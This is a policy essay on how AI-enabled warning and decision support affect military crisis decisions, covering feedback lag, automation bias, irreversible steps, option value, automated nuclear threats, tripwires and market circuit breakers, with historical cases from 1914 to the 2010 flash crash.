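The ship's Aegis combat system is a conventional automated system for tracking targets and controlling weapons, not a language model, and the captain made the decision to fire, so this was not an AI failure in the current sense. The case is still useful because it shows the difference between detecting an error and stopping its consequences. By 11:25 someone in the strike group had already spotted the friendly aircraft, so better software for spotting them would have helped very little after that.

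Signs of trouble had appeared much earlier. The data link that shared aircraft positions had been unreliable for weeks, and the system for telling friend from foe kept failing. The crew on duty did not know that this system was down, because the failures had not been properly reported up the chain of command. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that people on the cruiser did not challenge the mistake firmly enough. An automatic alert about the failing equipment could have helped in those weeks, when there was still plenty of time to act.

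### Why late corrections overshoot

A delayed response can do harm even when it arrives before the point of no return, because people acting on old information tend to correct too much. Someone adjusting a shower with a long pipe turns the tap to hot, feels no change, turns it further and gets scalded. The simplest equation for this is:

*dx/dt = −k · x(t − τ)*

The deviation, x, is how far something is from where it should be, such as the gap between a force's alert level and the level the threat justifies. The correction rate, k, is how strongly people correct for each unit of deviation, and τ (tau) is the lag in hours. The deviation would shrink smoothly towards zero if there were no lag, but with a lag people respond to the deviation as it was τ hours ago, so they keep correcting after it has gone.

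Suppose the alert level has been 10 points too high for some time and k is 0.5 per hour, so commanders start lowering it by 5 points an hour. With a lag of 1 hour, the excess falls to 5 points after one hour and 1.25 after two, then overshoots by less than half a point and settles. With a lag of 4 hours, commanders continue at the full rate for four hours, because their reports still show an excess of 10, and the level ends up 10 points too low. They go on lowering it, more slowly, until it is 15 points too low at hour 6, which leaves the force dangerously unready. The swing back will be larger still.

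Deviations die out if k·τ is below π/2, or about 1.57, and grow into ever larger swings if it is above. At exactly π/2, the solution x = cos(kt) swings forever without growing or shrinking. The lag is then a quarter of a cycle, so the delayed cosine is a sine and both sides of the equation equal −k·sin(kt).

The longest tolerable lag is therefore 1.57 divided by the correction rate, k. This is about 3.1 hours at a correction rate of 0.5 per hour and about 19 minutes at 5 per hour.

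This matters for AI because AI can raise the correction rate without shortening the lag. Leaders who need an hour to find out what has happened can correct successfully at a rate of 0.5 per hour. If automation lets their forces adjust ten times faster but the leaders still need an hour, their corrections make the swings worse. To avoid this, they can either get information sooner or make smaller corrections until it arrives.

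The equation describes a thermostat much better than a state. Nobody has measured k for a government, and a crisis has at least two sides, each reacting to the other. Leaders know that their information is old and can allow for it. They may also escalate on purpose, in which case the lag isn't the problem. Staying below π/2 does not make a crisis safe, since a single overshoot could start a war. The equation fits automated systems somewhat better, and fast trading programs reacting to one another worsened the US stock-market crash of May 2010. For governments, the figure of 19 minutes is only an illustration, but it is still true that the faster a state can respond, the fresher its information has to be.

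### Whether AI gives leaders more time

The argument that AI gives leaders more time rests mainly on faster processing. Chambers and colleagues reason that the earlier a government identifies a threat accurately, the longer it has to develop options and consult. Agahi expects AI to help operators rule out false alarms and concentrate on credible threats. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, quotes the commander of Strategic Command telling the Senate that AI would "enable and accelerate decision-making". Unlike an earlier warning, which gives leaders more time to decide, accelerated decision-making may only mean that they spend less time deciding.

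Writing for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2026, Slovic and Lin argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that warnings, images and reports can now arrive faster than people can digest them, and that AI may overwhelm leaders and speed up escalation.

Slovic and Lin argue that more accurate information would not be enough to prevent this. They describe a survey in which nearly 3,000 American adults considered a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner. Support for the strike was 31.6% among those told it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% among those told it would kill 2 million. When respondents later saw both options together, support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1%, but support for using one or the other rose to 40%. The casualty figures were explicit throughout, yet people's answers changed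 a great deal depending on which options they were shown. The survey involved neither AI nor a real crisis, so it is better evidence that accurate facts don't ensure good judgment than that AI speeds up escalation.

*AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that a warning can arrive before anyone understands what it means, because software speeds up detection far more easily than interpretation. When China held military exercises around Taiwan in May 2024, other governments could see the ships and aircraft but could not be sure whether they were a political signal, coercion or preparation for war.

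Leaders need less certainty to take a precaution than to reach a conclusion. They may raise readiness or move ships while still unsure, and the other side may see this as preparation for an attack. Each government may soon be reacting partly to the effects of its own precautions. RSIS recommends that leaders first ask whether a step is visible to others and whether it can be reversed.

How much usable time AI adds seems to depend on what leaders are waiting for. Software can find an answer sooner if it is already in the files, as it was with the Chinese ship, but faster processing can't supply one that depends on an event that hasn't happened yet, such as a fleet turning for home or a missile coming into radar view.

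Suppose a fleet leaves port at hour 0, analysts notice at hour 6, and its course reveals its purpose at hour 10. Leaders spend four hours unsure of that purpose. If AI detects the departure immediately, they spend ten. They could use the extra six hours to consult allies and prepare quietly, or to take precautions that alarm the other side. AI therefore probably gives leaders more time in slow crises, if they can resist acting on the warning too early. In a missile attack, it can add only a few minutes, at the stage when leaders know least.

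### Automation bias

Leaders may also lose the benefit of extra time if they rely on the machine instead of judging for themselves. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own judgment. In an experiment reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task an automated aid that was usually right. Those participants missed events that the aid failed to flag, and sometimes followed its mistaken instructions although reliable instruments contradicted them.

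Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who led the Pentagon's early AI work, thinks the danger is greatest in a crisis, when time is short, the evidence is ambiguous and stress is extreme. Kimball adds that AI systems are known for sounding confident when they are wrong. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini argue that time pressure, limited attention and the opacity of the software can together leave people with little part in a decision that is formally theirs. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons does not address this problem because it doesn't cover systems that only analyze or recommend, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*.

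Both kinds of error from the flight experiment have appeared in recent military cases. The analyst who accepted a chatbot's account of the Chinese ship's cargo acted on a wrong output. In the *Gettysburg* case, investigators partly blamed an "expectation and false belief" that the data link and identification system were working. This is closer to the other error, missing a danger because the equipment gave no alert.

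The commanders who prepared to board the ship are a less clear case, because they may not have known that AI had helped write the report. Shanahan had recommended in 2025 that officials disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. A similar rule for ordinary intelligence reports would have given those commanders a reason to check the report.

People sometimes trust machines too little. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task of identifying aircraft with help from an AI system or a human analyst. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much. The effect leveled off among those who knew the most. This is encouraging for training, though a brief introduction to AI might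 make officers worse at judging when to rely on it. More trust in the computer would also have helped the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, who made a mistake when the system was correct.

Officers who are told to be skeptical therefore also need an independent second source of information, as NORAD's officers had in 1979, and enough time to consult it. Governments should also be careful about judging improvement by speed, because staff who have stopped checking warnings will be faster too. If a headquarters reports that AI has cut the time it needs to judge a warning from an hour to five minutes, its superiors could put known errors into the reports its staff receive and count how many they catch.

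## Steps that cannot be taken back

How carefully leaders need to check a warning depends on what they intend to do about it. A false alarm does little harm if they only wake the cabinet, but it may start a war if they launch a missile. Most steps in a crisis fall between these two, and they can be hard to reverse for different reasons.

### Four kinds of irreversibility

Physical irreversibility is the simplest kind. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch or bring back the people it kills. Many military orders remain physically reversible until a late stage, so American forces could still turn back from the Chinese ship in 2026 after their aircraft had taken off.

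Political steps become irreversible because of what other people have been led to expect. President Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba on October 16, 1962, and for six days he could have decided to accept them with little public embarrassment. On October 22 he demanded their removal on television. He could still have changed his mind, but voters, allies and Soviet leaders would have seen him back down.

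A step is informationally irreversible when it reveals what a state knows or can do. An enemy that learns its messages are being read will change its codes. This is a particular problem for warning, because a government may have to reveal a secret source to convince its allies, and then lose it before it can provide the next warning.

Institutional irreversibility arises when leaders delegate authority, for example to a machine. They can usually take it back in principle, but in practice somebody has to notice that the machine is wrong and have the power and time to stop it, and the staff must still know how to do the work themselves. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* describes a person "on the loop" as someone who can stop an automated action but whose approval the system does not need. That person has control only while they can act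 before the machine does. Outsiders also have difficulty judging how much authority a state has delegated. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) found little clarity about what states mean by "human control" and similar terms.

The RSIS commentary distinguishes between internal alerts, reversible readiness, visible movements, public signals and alliance commitments. The table below adds to that list and ranks typical steps from easiest to hardest to undo. The order is a rough judgment and would vary between crises.

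| Step | What it takes to undo | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wake ministers or order more intelligence | A phone call | Less attention for the next alarm |
| Quietly raise readiness | Hours | Tired crews, and suspicion if the other side notices |
| Move ships or aircraft in plain view | Days | The other side's countermoves |
| Reveal a secret source or capability | Impossible | New enemy codes or repaired software |
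| Make a public threat or promise | A public retreat | A damaged reputation |
| Mobilize the whole army | Weeks | Economic disruption, and rivals who have mobilized too |
| Let a machine decide when to fire | Switching it off in time | Little, unless it has already fired |
| Fire on another state's forces | Impossible | Deaths and pressure to retaliate |
| Launch a nuclear missile | Impossible | Mass death and probable nuclear retaliation |

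A step that cannot be undone, such as revealing a source, can still do fairly little damage. A government can cancel a mobilization, but only at great expense.

### What waiting is worth

Economists worked out the value of keeping options open by studying choices such as whether to develop a wild valley now or preserve it for the time being. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considered such choices, as did the French economist Claude Henry in the same year. Development can't be undone, and the owner won't learn until later whether the valley is worth more wild or developed. Waiting lets the owner use that knowledge to choose between the two.

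Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the result as a formula. Let B(0) be the later benefit if the valley stays wild and B(1) the later benefit if the owner develops it, both unknown today. E stands for the expected, or average, value:

*option value = E[max{B(0), B(1)}] − max{E[B(0)], E[B(1)]}*

The first term is the value the owner can expect from learning the truth and then picking the better use. The second is the value the owner can expect from picking the use that looks better on average today. The difference is never negative, because someone who chooses after learning the truth does at least as well in every case. Even an owner who doesn't mind risk therefore has a reason to wait.

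The same reasoning applies to a warning. Suppose that a warning is true with probability 0.2. Acting on it now costs 10 if it is true and 50 if it is false, because the action would provoke a rival who had planned nothing. Waiting an hour to learn the truth costs 20 if the warning is true and nothing if it is false. The expected costs are:

*acting now: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 50 = 42*

*waiting: 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 0 = 4*

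Waiting leads to far less expected harm, even though it doubles the harm when the warning is true. If p is the probability that the warning is true, the expected harm is 10p + 50(1 − p) from acting now and 20p from waiting, so acting now is better only when p is above 50/60, or about 0.83.

In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) gives the equivalent rule for businesses: a firm should invest only when delaying a project would cost more than the expected value of what it would learn by waiting. In the example, waiting increases the loss by 10 if the warning is true and reduces it by 50 if the warning is false. These effects balance when the probability that the warning is true is 0.83.

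Waiting an hour helps leaders only if they learn something during it. Suppose that ignoring a true warning would cause a loss of 150, and that the warning has a 0.2 probability of being true. If leaders will learn nothing by waiting, their best choice is to ignore the warning, with an expected loss of 0.2 × 150 = 30. If they will learn the truth, the expected loss is 4, so the option to wait reduces it by 26. An hour's delay does not help if the missing fact will take a day to arrive.

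People can follow this logic, at least when they are calm. In *Experimental evidence on the irreversebility effect*, subjects who expected more information before a later choice kept their positions more flexible, as Henry's theory predicts. However, they were making investment choices and were not under threat.

### When delay is the irreversible step

Now suppose that waiting leads to a loss of 100 instead of 20 when the warning is true. If the probability that the warning is true is 0.2, waiting is still better, with an expected loss of 20 compared with 42 for acting. But the threshold for acting falls from 0.83 to 50 ÷ 140, or about 0.36. Leaders who think a warning is 40% likely to be true should now act, whereas they should have waited when the loss was 20.

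Losing an hour by waiting can be as irreversible as launching a missile. Economists who later applied the theory to pollution found the same problem. A government that cuts emissions early spends money it can't get back, but one that waits may allow damage it can't repair, so irreversibility alone isn't enough to decide between them.

In international crises, delay is most dangerous when one side might strike first or seize something quickly. Pre-emption is an attack on an enemy who seems about to attack. The pressure to pre-empt is strongest when a state's weapons are vulnerable, since it may lose them if it waits. Launch on warning is a response to the same fear. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational opponents could be driven toward pre-emption as each side's fear increased the other's.

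To see how that might happen, suppose a state would suffer 100 units of harm if the enemy struck first and 60 if it struck first itself, because the enemy could still retaliate. Striking first then makes sense only if the chance of an imminent attack is above 60%. If a first strike would destroy most of the enemy's missiles, the state might suffer only 20 units, and the threshold would fall to 20%. A false intelligence report that raises the estimated chance of attack from 5% to 25% would not justify striking in the first case but could start a war in the second. The enemy can make the same calculation, so it also has a reason to act quickly.

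A fait accompli is a gain that a state makes so quickly that its opponent must either accept it or start a larger fight to reverse it. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, give the example of the 1999 Kargil War, in which Pakistan put troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir and hoped that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result. India fought back, and Pakistan withdrew. A warning before the troops arrived might have let India block them without a war. (Negotiators worry about a slower version of this when they estimate breakout time, the time a state would need to gain what an agreement was meant to prevent.)

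In both situations, leaders have good reason to act on weaker evidence. A mistake also has worse consequences for them, because a pre-emptive attack on an enemy who was not about to attack is an act of aggression.

### Giving up the power to turn back

Arrow and Fisher's landowner can only gain from having more options, because the valley does not react to what the owner might do. A state can sometimes gain from having fewer options, because its opponent reacts to what it might do. Schelling (1980) makes this argument for deliberate commitment in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960.

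A threat to use nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed rival is hard to believe, since carrying it out would probably be suicidal. Schelling's answer was "the threat that leaves something to chance". A leader who would never choose nuclear war might still start a process that could end in one, and the rival might give way to stop it. The usual comparison is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so only the other driver can prevent the crash.

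Throwing out the steering wheel works only if the other driver sees it happen, believes the wheel was the real one and still has time to turn. If both drivers do it at the same time, they crash.

States can make it harder for themselves to back down by issuing public threats, keeping forces on high alert or giving junior officers launch authority. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a person must still decide to fire in each case. They argue that a computer could make the threat more believable because it takes no account of whether a launch would be ruinous unless somebody programs it to. The nearest real precedent is the Soviet system known as Dead Hand or Perimeter. Once activated, it used radiation, seismic and pressure sensors to check for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in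 a bunker. Because the system still relied on that officer and Moscow kept it secret during the Cold War, it was better suited to ensuring retaliation than to deterring an attack.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested their argument with a scenario set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against its forces there. In one version President Putin keeps the decision, while in the other an AI system launches automatically if Russian early-warning systems detect a NATO attack. They ran the experiment three times in Britain:

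| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Automation made nuclear use seem more likely | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes | No, about 39% either way |
| Automation made people more willing to back down | Yes | Not significantly | Yes, by 9 points |
| Automation made an accident seem more likely | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | Not significantly |

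The results for members of Parliament are odd, because automation made them more willing to back down without making them think a nuclear attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or that they may have found it easier to justify a retreat to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but with only 117 participants, the difference could also be partly due to chance.

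The experiments probably overstate what a real government would gain from automating its threats. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz concede that a state would find it very hard to prove this. It would not show its enemies the code, in case they found a weakness, and if automated threats work, leaders have a reason to bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest" and advise NATO countries not to build such systems. The finding that some politicians would give way is still worrying, because the hope that the threat will work is enough for a reckless leader to try it.

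### When the warning is false

An automated threat works by changing what the other side does. In a false alarm, the other side has not attacked, so there is no behavior to change, and the machine launches anyway. The threat is believable because nobody can intervene, but this also removes the pause in which people caught the false alarms of 1979 and 1983. In the worked example, automation commits leaders to acting immediately, with an expected loss of 42, when waiting would have an expected loss of 4.

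The 147 serious American false alarms between January 1979 and June 1980 give an idea of the scale, since they work out at roughly four every two weeks. Suppose that a machine would judge 99% of such alarms correctly. Over a two-week crisis, the chance of at least one mistaken launch would be:

*1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 4%*

Modern sensors may raise fewer alarms, and a good machine might judge more than 99% of them correctly. But forces on both sides move more in a crisis, which could produce more alarms and make them harder to judge. Even a much smaller chance of an accidental nuclear launch would be a terrible risk to take for the sake of shifting a few votes in a foreign parliament.

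A leader making such a threat may see the danger as partly useful. Schwartz and Horowitz note that if people fear an accident, they have another reason to back down. Making the system safer could therefore weaken the threat, so its owner has a reason not to try very hard to make it safer.

A better argument for automating retaliation is that leaders have less reason to launch in haste when they know retaliation is certain even if they die. But submarine-launched missiles provide much of the same reassurance without taking the decision away from people.

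### July 1914

The mobilizations before the First World War are the standard example of steps that leaders could not take back. Taylor (1969) argued in *War by Timetable* that the war was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables". Germany expected to fight France and Russia together and planned to defeat France while Russia was still slowly assembling its army. Each day of Russian preparation made that plan less likely to succeed, so German generals wanted to move early.

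Beliefs about war added to the pressure. Van Evera (1984) describes a "cult of the offensive" in which Europeans increasingly thought that attackers had the advantage and that wars would be short, although machine guns, barbed wire and railways all favored defenders. In terms of the worked example, they overestimated how much they would lose by waiting.

| Date in 1914 | Step | Could leaders still reverse it? |
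|---|---|---|
| July 5 | Germany promises Austria-Hungary unconditional support | Yes, at a political price |
| July 23 | Austria-Hungary gives Serbia a 48-hour ultimatum | Yes, but Vienna did not want to |
| July 26 | Russia begins its preparations for mobilization | Yes |
| July 28 | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia | Partly, since it could still have halted and negotiated |
| July 29–30 | The Tsar orders general mobilization, cancels it the same evening and orders it again the next day | Yes, as the first cancellation showed |
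| August 1–4 | Germany declares war on Russia and France and invades Luxembourg and Belgium | No |

In 1914, Russia's army could assemble and wait behind its own border, so the order to mobilize was expensive but reversible. Germany's mobilization plan sent troops into neutral countries almost at once, which made the order to mobilize very nearly an order to attack.

Many historians doubt that railway timetables forced leaders into war in 1914. Annika Mombauer argues in 1914-1918-online's *July Crisis 1914* that leaders in Vienna and Berlin deliberately risked a European war. Vienna wrote its ultimatum so that Serbia would refuse it, and told its envoy in Belgrade that whatever the reply, "you must break off relations and it must come to war". Rauchensteiner adds in *The First World War* that the Austrian emperor's war proclamation was largely ready before the ultimatum was sent.

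*New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduces a forum whose scholars disagree about how much the mobilizations mattered. Marc Trachtenberg doubts that military pressures overwhelmed politics, and is astonished at how little thought governments gave to the terms of a possible settlement. But Trachtenberg also thinks that Russia's secret preparations, which ministers approved on July 24 and 25, put real pressure on Germany to respond. Dale Copeland thinks Germany preferred a continental war to a peaceful settlement, and therefore considers the exact order of the mobilizations a distraction.

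Events in the last days of peace also suggest that leaders could still choose whether to mobilize and were not bound by a timetable. According to Oxford University Press (2014), Russia's war minister and chief of staff telephoned the Tsar on July 30, 1914, to press for general mobilization, and he refused. The foreign minister then argued the case in person and persuaded him that afternoon.

Still, the railways limited what leaders could do. Rauchensteiner explains that until the fifth day of mobilization, Austria-Hungary could stop or redirect its troop trains without losing much time, depending on whether Russia joined the war. When the army's chief of staff wanted to use this option at the end of July, railway officers said it would cause chaos, and troops needed against Russia went on towards Serbia. On August 1 the German emperor tried to send the whole army east after a misleading report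 that Britain might stay neutral. The chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, said this was impossible, although the general in charge of the railways later insisted that it could have been done.

The case against Taylor is strong on why war came, since Vienna wanted a war with Serbia and Berlin accepted the risk of a larger one. The timetables do more to explain why second thoughts came too late. The German chancellor tried to restrain Austria-Hungary only once it was clear that Britain would fight, and by then the warning margin was probably negative. The National Interest's *The Great War* calls the timetable theory mistaken but says it was of considerable value during the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy had read Barbara Tuchman's version of it and did not want to repeat 1914.

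### Four questions about a response

Dennis Phua's commentary for RSIS proposes four questions for leaders to ask before they act on an AI-enabled warning. Can others see the response? Can leaders reverse it if later information changes their assessment? Does it create commitments that are hard to undo? Does it narrow their options before they are confident about what is happening?

Russia's military preparations of July 26, 1914 were reversible and committed it to little. Its leaders hoped nobody would notice them, but the Germans did, and the secrecy probably made the preparations more alarming than open ones would have been.

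Suppose software reports that a rival is loading troops onto landing ships, and analysts put the chance of an invasion at 20%. Ordering another satellite pass raises no difficulty on any of the four questions. Recalling crews from leave is nearly as safe, though a rival with its own AI tools may spot it in phone data or social media posts. A carrier group sent towards the area can turn round, but the rival can see it and may send ships in reply. A televised promise to defend the threatened island is hard to withdraw and leaves less room for a deal. Allowing coastal missile batteries to fire without human approval does badly on the last question, because software might take the next decision before anyone knows whether the invasion is real. This is so even though the rival can't see the change and an officer can reverse it.

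All four questions count against acting, which is their main weakness. Phua accepts that delay is sometimes too dangerous, but none of the questions covers the harm that delay could do. Visibility can also be an advantage, since a fleet has to be seen to deter anyone.

Leaders should also ask what they would lose by waiting if the warning is true, and whether they can quietly reduce that loss. Suppose they think the warning is 40% likely to be true, and that waiting would lead to a loss of 100 if it is. The expected loss from waiting is then 40. If the expected loss from acting now is 34, they should act. But if they can wake crews and fuel aircraft inside their hangars, and this cuts the loss from waiting to 20, the expected loss from waiting falls to 8, and they can wait while they check the warning.

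## Tripwires that fix the response in advance

During a crisis, leaders lose time by weighing the harm that waiting could cause. They can do some of that work beforehand by setting a tripwire, which is a threshold paired with the response that will follow if something crosses it.

Strategists also use "tripwire" for troops stationed where an attacker cannot avoid them. The American, British and French garrisons in West Berlin could not have held the city against the Soviet army, but an attack on them would have drawn their countries into the war. Such troops deter an attack by making a wider war hard to avoid. Only the alarm threshold matters for early warning, and its purpose is nearly the opposite, since it should give people a chance to stop before a war widens.

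### What a usable tripwire contains

A tripwire needs an indicator that people can measure, a threshold, a response, a person with the authority to carry it out, and a rule for resetting it afterwards. Governments often announce a threshold and leave out the rest. In August 2012 President Obama said that moving or using "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons in Syria would cross a red line. He didn't specify how much that was or what the United States would do. By June 2013 American intelligence had concluded that Syria had used the weapons on a small scale. After a much larger sarin attack near Damascus that August, Obama asked Congress to authorize strikes. Congress hesitated, and Russia helped arrange a deal to remove Syria's declared stockpile. The deal may have been better than strikes, but nobody could have predicted it from the red line.

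A military staff that relies on AI-written intelligence could draft something more definite:

| Part | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Indicator | An AI system wrote, summarized or translated any of the intelligence behind an order |
| Threshold | The order would send forces towards another state's ships, aircraft or territory |
| Response | Forces may get ready but not depart until a checker has read the original material and found a second source that does not derive from it |
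| Authority | An intelligence officer on duty in a different command, with a named deputy for every shift |
| Reset | The hold ends when the checker signs. After two hours without an answer, the senior commander decides and records the reasons. A revised report needs a new check |

Forces under attack would be exempt. This rule would have kept the aircraft on the ground in the Chinese ship case. A cargo ship at 15 knots covers 30 nautical miles in two hours, so the delay would have done little harm. The rule would be useless against an incoming missile.

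The indicator is the weakest part of the draft, because a finished report may not show that AI helped write it. A staff could require analysts to label such reports, but analysts forget to when they are tired, so it could instead apply the hold to every report. The extra checks seem worth it for an operation as rare as boarding a foreign ship.

Some tripwires have a number as their threshold, and that number has to allow for the lag:

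*highest safe threshold = danger level − rate of increase × lag*

Suppose commanders believe they would lose control of a border at 20 armed encounters a day. If the daily number is rising by 3 each day and a response takes 2 days to work, they need to respond at 20 − 3 × 2 = 14. If automation doubles the rate of increase, the threshold drops to 8. The count might reach 8 in an ordinary bad week, so a faster crisis forces commanders to accept more false alarms.

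### Why decide beforehand

The most obvious benefit of deciding on a response in advance is that it saves time. In the faster version of the invented crisis, the response came two hours late, and having the decision ready could have saved more than two hours.

People who write a rule before a crisis also don't yet have an operation of their own to defend. Once aircraft are in the air, someone has to argue for turning them round, and that argument is easier to win if everyone has already agreed on the condition for doing so. A rule makes inaction visible too, because an inspector can ask who had the duty to act and when. Without a rule, a commander who does nothing can say that the situation was unclear.

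The drawback of fixing a response in advance is that whoever writes the rule knows less than the person on duty. Chatham House found that individuals had several times prevented nuclear use by going against protocol. This is a strong argument against making every response automatic, but it applies much less to a rule that only requires people to stop and check. Launch on warning is also a tripwire in this sense if leaders commit to it in advance, and a false alarm then does far more harm than a two-hour hold.

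### The crash of May 6, 2010

The best-studied tripwire for machines that react to other machines comes from finance. On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 9%, mostly within minutes, and soon regained much of the loss. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) jointly investigated and published their findings that September, in a series listed in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

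The inquiry traced the fall to a fund manager who set a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. High-frequency traders, whose computers can trade within fractions of a second, bought the contracts for nine minutes, then sold heavily for three. Their selling raised the volume, so the program sold faster. For the next minute and a half, the high-frequency traders mostly traded contracts with each other because too few longer-term investors wanted to buy.

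At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure then eased, buying interest grew and prices began to recover. The original program kept selling until 2:51, as prices rose. The pause had therefore interrupted the other traders' reactions to one another without removing the seller.

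CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with giving people time to enter, change or cancel orders. The company has an interest in that account, and one episode can't show what would have happened without the pause. A joint advisory committee to the two regulators also thought the pause had worked well, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news. That seems right, since a trader can't find out in five seconds whether a bank has failed.

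The pause also covered only one market. Many individual shares kept falling after the futures began to recover, and some traded for a penny. The market-wide halts in place in 2010 did not trigger. The official account of the cause may be incomplete, since a London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to placing deceptive orders in E-Minis that American authorities said had contributed to the crash.

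### The halts now in force

American exchanges now use thresholds for the whole market and for single stocks. The table draws on an SEC guide for investors, *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, and the *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) of the LULD Plan Operating Committee, which runs the single-stock system.

| What the exchanges watch | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 against the previous day's close | Down 7% or 13% | 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
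| S&P 500 against the previous day's close | Down 20% | No more trading that day |
| Larger companies' stocks and some funds, above $3 | 5% from the average of the last five minutes | Five-minute pause if the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds |
| Most other stocks above $3 | 10% | The same |
| Stocks from $0.75 to $3 | 20% | The same |
| Stocks below $0.75 | 75% or 15 cents, whichever is less | The same |

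For many stocks the percentages double in the last 25 minutes of the day.

The 15-second wait filters out most alarms. In 2025 stocks reached a price limit 97,195 times, but trading paused only 10,763 times, about 11%. In the other cases the price moved back or the orders at the limit disappeared before the wait ended. A military staff can use a similar wait if it has a check that takes seconds, such as a call to a radar station, and if nothing irreversible can happen in the meantime.

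A trading pause helps only if someone useful can arrive during it, and regulators have adjusted the response for overnight trading. US exchanges were due to start overnight trading late on December 6, 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). At night there will be a 20% price limit in each direction for most stocks and no automatic pause. An exchange can still halt a stock, which then stays closed until the overnight session ends. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) justifies the wait on the grounds that more people are likely to be trading by then.

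Thresholds also go out of date. US stock exchanges adopted market-wide trading halts after the crash of 1987, and IEX's *Price Discovery During Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* notes that these triggered only once before 2020, on October 27, 1997. The thresholds were then a fixed number of points on the Dow, which had risen so far that a fall of about 7% was enough to close the market for the day. Exchanges now recalculate the levels daily as percentages. The halts triggered four times in March 2020, and the exchanges reviewed each case in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group* (2021). The New York Stock Exchange then proposed regular testing, which can confirm that the mechanism works but not that its thresholds are still right. The SEC noted that the plan did not include any continuing assessment of whether the design was still appropriate.

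### Rivals that share no exchange

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* proposes battlefield circuit breakers. Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton would combine the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons into an "escalation metric". A treaty would require every military AI system to pause or scale back offensive action when the metric rose too fast. Surveillance would keep running so that commanders could still see what was happening.

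Brown, Gould and Hamilton recognize the main difficulty, which is that an exchange can stop everyone at once, while no one in a war can. Buyers and sellers also accept the exchange's prices, whereas two armies would dispute the metric that triggers a halt. The exchanges canceled the most extreme trades of May 2010 afterwards, but no authority can undo the sinking of a ship. A pause also favors whoever moved last. An attacker who seized an island just before the halt would hold it during the halt, so the defender would have good reason to switch the circuit breaker off. To prevent a wider war, Brown, Gould and Hamilton accept the risk of short-term defeats for defenders, but a small country next to a large one might not.

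A more modest version does carry over, because a state can build a pause into its own systems without anyone's consent, as the Chicago exchange did in a single market. If two automated defenses are reacting mainly to each other, slowing one weakens the cycle. The state loses some speed, so it would make sense to pause only offensive actions and leave missile defense running. In 2010 many trading firms switched off their own programs at the same time, which left even fewer buyers. A military pause could do similar harm if it also cut off the radar data or the hotline that people needed to calm down.

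### AI developers' if–then commitments

AI companies have experimented with tripwires more publicly than armed forces have. Under an if–then commitment, a developer whose model has a certain dangerous capability must have certain safeguards in place or delay the model. The newsletter Transformer names METR, the researcher Paul Christiano, Holden Karnofsky and the UK government among the pioneers of the idea. Anthropic published the first company framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have followed.

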